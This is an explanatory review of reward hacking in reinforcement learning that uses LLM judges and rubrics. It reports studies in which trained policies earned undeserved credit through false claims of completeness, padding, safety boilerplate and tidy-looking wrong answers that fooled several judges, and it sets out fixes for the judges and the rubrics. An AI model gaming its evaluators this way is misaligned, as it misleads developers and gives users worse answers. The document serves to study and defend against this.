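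Replacing the judge can change which items rank highest, as well as the level of the scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when a newer version replaced an older one. Part of this was noise, since the top 30% also varies between runs of the same version. Beyond that noise, the new version accounted for 12 percentage points of the change for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma.

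Newer model versions were sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a small test set and 0.73 on a larger one. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though it wrote a different, specific assessment of each. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, but it remained at least 42% below the older version's.

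If a new judge adds the same amount to every score, GRPO's updates stay the same, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The reward curve will still jump, and a reader could mistake the jump for progress. If the new judge ranks responses differently, the policy starts learning something else. If the judge gives almost every response the same score, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did, the policy learns very little.

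Zhang and Yang propose that developers test a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before switching to it. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, developers can adjust the scores. If the ranking has changed, they should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If the scores have bunched together, they should not use the new judge. The procedure gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of commercial models, though Zhang and Yang had set its thresholds after seeing some of the data.

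A developer who uses a commercial judge may not get to choose when the switch happens. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that some model names are aliases that the provider can point to a different version. During that study, one provider withdrew a judge between two rounds of essay scoring. All 12 of the researchers' check requests failed, so they had to leave the judge out of the second round. An open model avoids this risk because the developer can keep a copy of the weights.

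## How can one tell whether the rubric or the judge is at fault?

The wine-stain rubric awards points for blotting, for soaking and for covering every step. One answer leaves out the soak but claims to be complete, and the judge wrongly gives it credit for covering every step because of that claim. Another answer gives every step correctly but then recommends drying the shirt on a hot radiator, which can set any remaining wine. The judge applies the rubric correctly when it gives this answer full marks, because no criterion mentions heat.

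Both answers score too high, but for different reasons. With the false claim, the criterion is sound and the judge misapplied it. The developer can fix this by retraining the judge, replacing it, or finding an instruction that makes it check more carefully. With the radiator, the rubric omits a failure, so a judge retrained to apply the criteria more accurately would still give full marks. The developer has to change the rubric, for example by adding a penalty for recommending heat.

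A developer can tell the two faults apart by grading the same responses in different ways. If stronger judges using the same rubric deny credit that the original judge gave, the original judge probably made an error. If they give the credit but prefer a different answer when judging without the rubric, the rubric is probably missing something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI ran both checks on policies they had trained.

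### Four runs and a panel of three

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 scientific ones. They trained on each set once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, using the same training settings for all four runs. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the reference judgement. It used the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judges but had no influence on the reward.

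Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the policy's responses to 1,000 prompts per field. In the table, a false credit is a criterion that the judge marked as met but the panel did not. The figures are shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | False credits, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
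| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

The weak judge was not an unusual choice. Gunjal and colleagues also trained with GPT-4o-mini, and it costs much less to run than gpt-oss-120b.

### The exploitation rate

When the proxy reward rises, the policy may have improved, or it may have found more ways to get undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at credit that the policy had recently gained. Every 25 training steps, they graded its responses to 300 test prompts and compared the verdicts with those from 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of newly gained credit that all three panel members reject:

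$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, U_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met at step $t$ but did not at the previous check, and $U_{i,k}$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. Each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose that at training step 100 the policy's wine-stain answer only recommends blotting, which earns 3 points. At training step 125 the answer adds the soak, omits the wash, and includes a claim that it covers every cleaning step. The training judge now also credits the soak (3 points) and the claim of completeness (4 points). The panel accepts the soak and unanimously rejects the claim. The exploitation rate counts only newly credited points, so it is 4/7, or 57%. If one panel member had accepted the claim, the rate would have been zero, so the measure tends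 to understate exploitation.

*Rubric Dropout* uses a simpler measure, the fraction of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects. This measure includes false credit the policy was already getting before training, whereas the exploitation rate includes only what each stretch of training added.

| Field | Weak judge, first check to last | Strong judge, range over the run |
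|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most new credit was false in both fields, while the false share showed no upward trend with the strong judge. The 65% figure for the medical policy excludes credit it had gained earlier and kept, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole score was false. The false share can rise because genuine improvements become rarer, even if the policy gains no more false credit than before. This probably contributed here, since the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score was highest at or near the end.

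The results on HealthBench were similar. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor on the panel, graded these responses.

Using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these models higher scores, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

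### How far to trust the panel

The panel consists of language models, so some of the credit it rejected may have been deserved. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They scored each judge from 0 to 100 using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies passes and fails. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

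The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. So the panel may not always have been right when it rejected 15% to 28% of the new credit from gpt-oss-120b. Some of those disagreements may have been over criteria that competent graders read differently. The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained to satisfy a judge, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the panel recognises exploits.

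Requiring all three panel members to agree makes a mistaken rejection less likely, because leading judges tend to make different mistakes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labelled verdicts about research reports and the work of coding agents. The errors of three leading judges, from the same companies as the panel, overlapped on average by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding.

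A constant bias in the panel could make every exploitation rate too high, but it would not easily explain why the rate rose with one training judge and stayed level with the other. Each configuration had only one training run, so smaller differences, such as those between medicine and science, could be due to chance. The contrast between the judges is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in both fields, and the rise under the weak judge appeared at three model sizes.

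### An instruction that the judge already had

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's and described what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them.
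- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the response had at most implied it.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same. These proportions also barely changed during training or between the two fields.

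The grading prompt already included an obvious patch for the largest group, an instruction to require every part of a criterion: "Only return true if all of the criteria are met." It also included another of the usual text patches, an instruction to give an explanation before each verdict. The panel received the same prompt and rejected the responses in this group, which suggests that the wording was clear enough for a stronger model to follow.

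The instruction may still have prevented some errors, since no run left it out. Another part of the prompt may have weakened it, because it lets the judge accept a response that contains only some of the examples a criterion gives after "such as" or "including". A weak judge could easily extend this exception to a list in which every item is required. Grading each criterion in a separate call would probably not have helped much, because it changed agreement by less than 1.5 points in the comparison with medical experts.

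Peng and colleagues tested a stricter prompt on a fifth of their items and found that its effect depended on the judge. The prompt required a response to meet each criterion explicitly and completely. On coding tasks, it raised balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria) by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for gpt-oss-120b, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. On research reports, it lowered gpt-oss-120b's balanced accuracy by 2.6 points. Some of these changes may be noise, because a fifth of the coding items is only about 170. But the researchers also found that judges sometimes accept partial answers and sometimes invent requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. A stricter prompt could reduce the first kind of error and cause more of the second.

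Revising the prompt or rubric can work better when the judge has never had the relevant instruction. The original prompt in *OPD Before RL* did not mention self-praise. When the researchers told the same judge not to credit mere claims of correctness or compliance, it cut the policy's average score by about half. For a policy trained by a different method, the same procedure lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop is weak evidence that the new prompt spares good answers, because the researchers regraded only responses flagged by a keyword search. Those were 1.7% of this policy's responses, so the score could hardly have fallen further.

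If the judge's prompt doesn't address the error, a developer can easily test whether the rubric is at fault by adding an instruction and regrading the stored responses. If the prompt already forbids the error and stronger models avoid it with the same prompt, the judge is more likely to be at fault.

### When better judges prefer the worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for faults in the rubrics by comparing the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged without rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On 304 (70%) of the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original when it did not.

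The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness, with 90.2% of their weight on criteria for what an answer contains (presence-based) and only 8.6% on criteria for what it should avoid or get right (absence-based). During training, the share of presence-based weight the policy earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the absence-based share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

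Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers followed individual prompts through training to see what accompanied this growth. When an answer met more presence-based criteria, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect did not rise (−0.01). On this evidence, the policy made more incorrect claims because it made more claims overall, not because it became less accurate per claim.

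Judging without a rubric still requires a standard, and the instructions supplied one. The factual correctness scale is based on the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower rating. Under the instructions, an answer that lists many items, several of them wrong, should also score below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises the length that the rubrics encouraged. With other instructions, the preference for the original model might have been weaker.

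*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in medicine with a smaller policy and three training runs, though it attributes part of the decline to adding up the criteria. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of comparisons and another in 93.6%. In science, the first judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the second in 90.3%, so a developer using a single judge could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose. Judging without a rubric therefore needs more than one judge and, ideally, some human checks.

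The four runs also show roughly how much of the problem came from the judge and how much from the rubric. In medicine, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The better judge therefore avoided more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science. The rubric can't account for all of the remaining decline, since the strong judge made errors too. Still, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, also concludes from these runs that a better judge does not fix a badly specified rubric.

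Results on HealthBench suggest that the balance of criteria may matter. Its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on absence-based criteria, and judgements made with and without the rubric conflicted less there. Judging with the rubric favoured the trained model while judging without it favoured the original on 33% of the prompts without ties, compared with 70% on the earlier set of prompts. Because the prompts also differed, the mix of criteria may not be the reason. No run changed the mix to test whether the decline would shrink.

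### Criteria that are open to interpretation

Judge error and rubric omission are not always clearly distinct. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write tasks and rubrics in medicine, law, finance and science. They collected 12,147 cases in which the response with the highest rubric score lost to a lower-scoring response when the two were compared without a rubric. They then used GPT-5.5 to assign a cause to each case.

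| Cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalises | 33% |
| A loosely worded criterion | 29% |
| The comparison without a rubric was wrong | 17% |
| A criterion that is itself wrong or too narrow | 14% |
| A demand for evidence that the judge can't check | 6% |
| No credit for something the task requires | 1% |

One market report treated an entire market as a single firm's revenue and still beat a sounder report by 0.68 to 0.32, because the rubric clearly omitted a penalty for that mistake. In another case, two medical notes were interchangeable, but one scored 1.00 because it used the criterion's term for a structure and the other scored 0.68 because it used a synonym. Either a more sensible judge or a better-worded criterion would have fixed that score.

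Omissions and loose wording tended to occur together. In about two thirds of the cases assigned to either cause, GPT-5.5's second choice was the other. The classification has no category for a judge that misapplies a clear criterion, so it can't measure what share of the faults lies with the judge. In the same classification, comparisons without a rubric were wrong in 12% of the medical cases and 24% of the others, so they need checking.

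New criteria can address an omission in the rubric without any change to the judge. One of the medical tasks asked how to prevent a stroke in an 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls. The rubric did not penalise answers that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk or recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without justification. Dai and colleagues report that the policy's reward on this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48 after criteria for these errors were added.

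It is harder to be sure that loose wording has been fixed. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people, because the new wording had given them a shared interpretation that was no closer to the human one. A developer who clarifies a criterion therefore needs human verdicts on a sample of responses, since consensus among judges could mean that they now make the same mistake.

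### A stopping signal without a panel

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would write if it could see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy sees both the prompt and the rubric and writes 10 responses to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable each response is under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

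$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{i,j} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}_{i,j}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of responses to each, and $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because the policy is less likely to write such a response when it can't see the rubric. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.75 and the other stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.15, which means the policy has learned to write more like this without seeing the rubric.

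The signal is useful because the policy could already write high-scoring answers when it saw the rubric. Before training, the panel gave the medical policy 0.75 when it saw the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. In the runs with the weak judge, the score with the rubric stayed high throughout, so the signal compared the policy with a stable target.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's own score did not indicate this peak. Across the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap would have given a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below that of the ideal choice. Choosing by the training judge's score would have given a panel score 0.45 to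 1.81 points below it.

The signal can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because its target answers were written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept improving until the end of training, although judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

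## Does a policy trained against a patched judge find another way to score?

Tests on stored responses can't show what a policy will do once a patch stops its exploits from earning points. To find out, researchers have to change the judge's text or the scoring rule, train a policy on the new reward, and assess that policy independently.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an unusually thorough set of such runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions for 300 steps. The judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers varied the reward, mostly one feature at a time, and did three training runs with nearly every version.

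DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored each policy in two ways. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training. These measure whether the response gets the decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of these runs, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps. One user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

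The measured fall in appropriateness depends on the judge. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, the score dropped only from 78.0 to 69.8. DeepSeek's judgments deserve more weight because it was independent of the reward and its agreement with physicians (0.62, where 1 is perfect) was almost as high as physicians' agreement with one another (0.65).

### Grouping the criteria

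Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Paraphrasing alone changed it by 1.1, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are too small to distinguish from noise. A policy could evidently raise its reward by omitting the most important recommendation and naming one more relevant item without explaining it.

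The ProRubric patch keeps the requirements but changes how they combine into a score. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It then rewrites each group as a paragraph, ending in a failure clause that describes what would make a response fail the group. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the response earns the group's points only if it meets every requirement in it.

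Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v_k$ be the share of the rubric's total weight that belongs to group $G_k$. The reward is then

$$r = \sum_k v_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i$$

Suppose the policy meets each criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The benefit of getting better at criterion $i$ in group $G_k$, per unit of improvement in $p_i$, is

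$$v_k \prod_{j \in G_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

This benefit equals the criterion's share of the weight when the score is a plain sum, however hard the criterion is to meet. When criteria are grouped, the benefit also depends on how often the response meets the others in the group.

Suppose a group of four equally weighted criteria carries 20% of the total weight, and the policy meets three easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. With a plain sum, a gain of ten percentage points on any of the four adds 0.005 to the expected reward. With grouping, the same gain adds about 0.0016 on an easy criterion and 0.0146 on the hard one, nine times as much. The drawback is that a policy that never meets the hard criterion gets no reward or training signal from the group.

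The table shows the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Length is the average number of characters in a response.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Plain sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Plain sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
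| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause. That is fair for length alone, but the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the run doesn't show how a brief answer would have scored. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving formatting and duplicate criteria zero weight didn't help either.

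Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost (about a third). Asking the judge for one rating of the whole list recovered slightly more, and it needs only a new judge prompt. The rewritten paragraphs and failure clauses therefore added little in medicine. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, about the same as the spread between repeated runs. When GPT-5.6-luna judged the same policies, simple grouping scored 22.4 and the single rating 21.6, compared with 20.3 for ProRubric and 14.4 for the plain sum.

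In science, the rewriting did matter. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while simple grouping and the single rating each recovered at most 3.2. The science criteria require things like a derivation, and the researchers suspect that a judge has trouble checking several of those at once from a bare list.

### A faulty sum or missing criteria?

ProRubric's policy still ended 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, and its answers were more than three times as long. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which is still a sum across groups of criteria, so covering another group raises it regardless of how the response does on the others. One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted its 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36)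 and clear communication (20). A response that fails to send this person to urgent care loses the 59 points for the first group but can still earn the other 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

The run with a single group casts doubt on this as the whole explanation. With one group, a response must meet every criterion to earn anything, so there are no group scores to add up. Yet appropriateness was 36.9, the same as with several groups, and the answers were nearly as long. The policy trained against the judge that gave one overall rating did no better, although that judge had no explicit sum either. A likelier reason for the remaining gap is that most of the criteria concern content. A longer answer is more likely to contain everything required, and nothing in the reward penalizes the extra length.

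That favours the view in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the problem comes from failures the rubric leaves unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests this view directly by adding one fixed criterion to every rubric: the response must answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the plain sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping had achieved. With ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage did not fall in either case.

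The new criterion asks for almost what the clinicians' criteria check, so this is partly training on the test. The judge also applied it crudely, responding mostly to added material and barely to missing advice. It marked the criterion unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% of the same answers with extra rubric terms added, and only 57% when the researchers deleted the key sentence. DeepSeek reviewed a sample of the unmet verdicts on the untrained model's answers and rated about half of them unjustified.

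Dai and colleagues provide further evidence that better criteria help. Before training on a task, their system has a model write a useless answer that satisfies the rubric, and an honest answer written without seeing the rubric. The system then adds criteria that credit the honest answer or penalise the useless one. A 9-billion-parameter policy trained with this step scored 2.7 points higher on HealthBench Professional, a set of physician-written tasks, than one trained in the same system without the step. The repairs were incomplete because the model sometimes found a new loophole in the revised rubric, and each task went into training after at most two rounds of repair.

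Changing the sum and adding the missing criterion each recovered about 30% of the loss in medicine, and together they recovered 61%, so both explanations are partly right.

Supervised fine-tuning on good answers scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric for coverage, so a model of this size can do well on both. It did worse on some tests outside medicine, though. The researchers also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. At a moderate setting, appropriateness stayed at 27.9 for the policy trained on the plain sum but reached 48.0 for ProRubric's policy, which kept nearly half of its gain in coverage. The penalty seems to work better once the easiest points are no longer available.

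The same exploit appeared in only some domains. On a separate set of criteria, training on the plain sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative writing. The researchers can't yet explain the increase.

### A judge that answers before it reads

One patch closed an exploit for questions with a single right answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and judge them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

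After the policy was trained, the judge passed 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge passed 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. The wrong answers it passed were shorter on average than before, so the new errors did not depend on padding. These answers had tidy working with arithmetic mistakes.

Zhou tried several repairs on a subset of 128 problems. With the original prompt, the judge accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9%. The commit-first version required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing that result with the policy's, and passed the policy's answer only if the two matched. This reduced the rate to 1.2%, or about one of the 90 or so wrong answers in the subset.

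Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which a judge that starts from the policy's answer tends to find reasons to accept it. But the two versions differ in more than timing. The commit-first version replaces the judge's score with a check for a match, so an answer can't pass on a persuasive explanation alone. The original judge also had to return its score before its explanation, in a reply of at most 256 tokens. If the recompute prompt kept that format, the judge had no room to write out a solution before giving its score, even though it was told to solve the problem.

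For training, Zhou used a stricter version of the commit-first approach. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, which earned the reward only if it matched the judge's. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This result applies only to the version that hides the answer, because Zhou did not use the commit-first prompt as a training reward.

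The result held for a second policy, Gemma-3-12B. In three of five runs with Gemma's own verdicts as the reward, judge scores rose but accuracy did not. When Qwen3-4B solved the problems blind, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.005 in all three runs Zhou tried.

Neither policy became more accurate under the repaired reward. The patch only stopped the policies from being rewarded for convincing wrong answers. A policy rewarded for answers that were actually correct gained just three percentage points in the same set-up, so the judge was not what limited learning.

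Unlike this approach, adding more judges failed. Zhou trained a policy with a reward that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all accept an answer. The share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in the reward also accepted wrong answers more often, up from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned to make errors that look right to language models in general.

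### Which tasks allow it

The method needs a final answer that software can match, and a judge that can solve the problem. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, which gives

$$\text{false-positive rate} \leq 1 - \text{the judge's accuracy at solving the problems}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it could reason freely, so the ceiling was 7%. That leaves one exploit, which is to reproduce the judge's own wrong answers. A policy would be more likely to learn this if it and the judge came from the same model and tended to make the same errors. Two rounds of training produced no sign of this, but they were short.

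Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each programming task and had a judge pick the one it rated highest, which mimics optimisation without any training. The gap is the share of chosen programs that the judge passed minus the share that passed hidden tests. Committing to a solution first cut this gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

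For the wine stain, the judge could write its own washing instructions, but two good answers would rarely match word for word. A judge would have to decide whether they give the same advice, which would again expose it to persuasive text. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests in advance, but leaves this for later work.

### Charging for every sentence

Open-ended tasks need another way to penalize padding. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary rubric reward measures recall, or how much of the desired content a response contains. The paper adds precision, the share of the response that is both needed and true.

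Their method, called FORK, splits a response into $n$ units of about one sentence. The judge matches units to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one point of credit to share equally among its units, so a fact stated four times earns each sentence a quarter of a point. A unit counts as necessary ($N_i = 1$) if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each response. Separately, the judge decides whether the unit is factually correct ($C_i = 1$). Precision and the reward are

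$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i, \qquad r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $R$ is rubric coverage and $\beta$ sets how much coverage matters relative to precision.

Suppose a wine-stain answer has ten sentences, five of them necessary and correct, and covers 80% of the rubric. With $\beta = 1$ it scores 0.62. If the policy adds ten sentences of general laundry advice, coverage stays at 80% but precision halves, and the score drops to 0.38. A reward based on coverage alone would be 0.8 for both answers.

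Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts with several rewards. The figures below come from GPT-5.4, which was not used in training. For the win rate, it compared each policy's answers with those of the untrained model, without using a rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
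| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage with heavier penalties | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Precision and coverage, no credit sharing | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The third row shows the patch most developers would try first. It added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the response to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. It barely helped. The fifth row applies the same two standards to each sentence instead, and the win rate rose from 4.3% to 44.0%.

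A plausible reason is that a long answer almost always contains something superfluous. If all 16 responses to a prompt fail the general criterion, the criterion can't distinguish between them, whereas counting sentences gives a slightly tighter answer a slightly higher reward. The form of the criterion may also explain why a single addition had a larger effect in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the appropriateness criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight.

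How precision and coverage are combined also matters. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average of the two, precision rose to 55.3 but coverage fell to 26.2, because the policy could make up for missing content by writing less. The weighted sum had the opposite problem. The formula above limits this trade-off because a very low value of either term pulls the whole score down.

FORK's answers were still 45% longer than the untrained model's, but the extra length was mostly useful. GPT-5.4 rated them higher for completeness and safety, slightly lower for factual correctness (4.81 against 4.90 out of 7) and lower for conciseness. The win rates partly reflect an evaluation prompt that favors short answers, as the reward does. With a different prompt, FORK's win rate was 84.8%, and the version without credit sharing was within 0.2 percentage points of that. The evidence that FORK improves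 on ordinary rubric rewards is much stronger than the evidence that credit sharing helps.

The policy can still gain reward from a false statement that the judge marks as correct. In a test on 40 responses, the training judge's verdicts correlated with those of three leading models at 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 for necessity.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows what can happen when precision has a gap of this kind. The researchers were training a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When they rewarded recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. They switched to a reward that combined recall and precision, but with long training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its final verdicts got worse. They then instructed the judge comparing the critiques to check for repetition first. FORK's credit sharing guards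 against this repetition from the start, because each repeat dilutes the credit of the others.

### Three ways to control length

A reward term based on length requires no judgement about content, and it can go wrong very quickly. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes an experimental version of its model that was trained on a judge's rankings. The model reasons privately before it answers. The judge saw only the answers, so its reward did not control the length of the reasoning, which began to drift.

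The developers first gave a bonus to the response in each group with the shortest reasoning. The average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores went up. The bonus kept favoring shorter reasoning, however short it had already become, because some response in each group was always the shortest. The judge never saw the reasoning, so the developers couldn't detect the loss from its scores.

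Next they rewarded a target length, with less reward on either side of it. Reasoning still shrank by 60%, and the model lost more than 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition that requires long reasoning. The version they kept penalises only reasoning beyond a generous limit. They report that it preserved the judge's scores without pulling the policy towards any particular length. Once the policy is under the limit, changing its length further doesn't increase the reward from the length term, as it could in the other two designs.

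The final length control did not prevent other side effects of training on the judge. The policy gained 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 8.8 on a general-knowledge test. But when a task required copying a short phrase from a passage, the policy put the phrase in a conversational sentence, and its scores on such tasks fell by 24 to 38 points. When asked to translate into English, it used the right script only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the original text instead of translating it.

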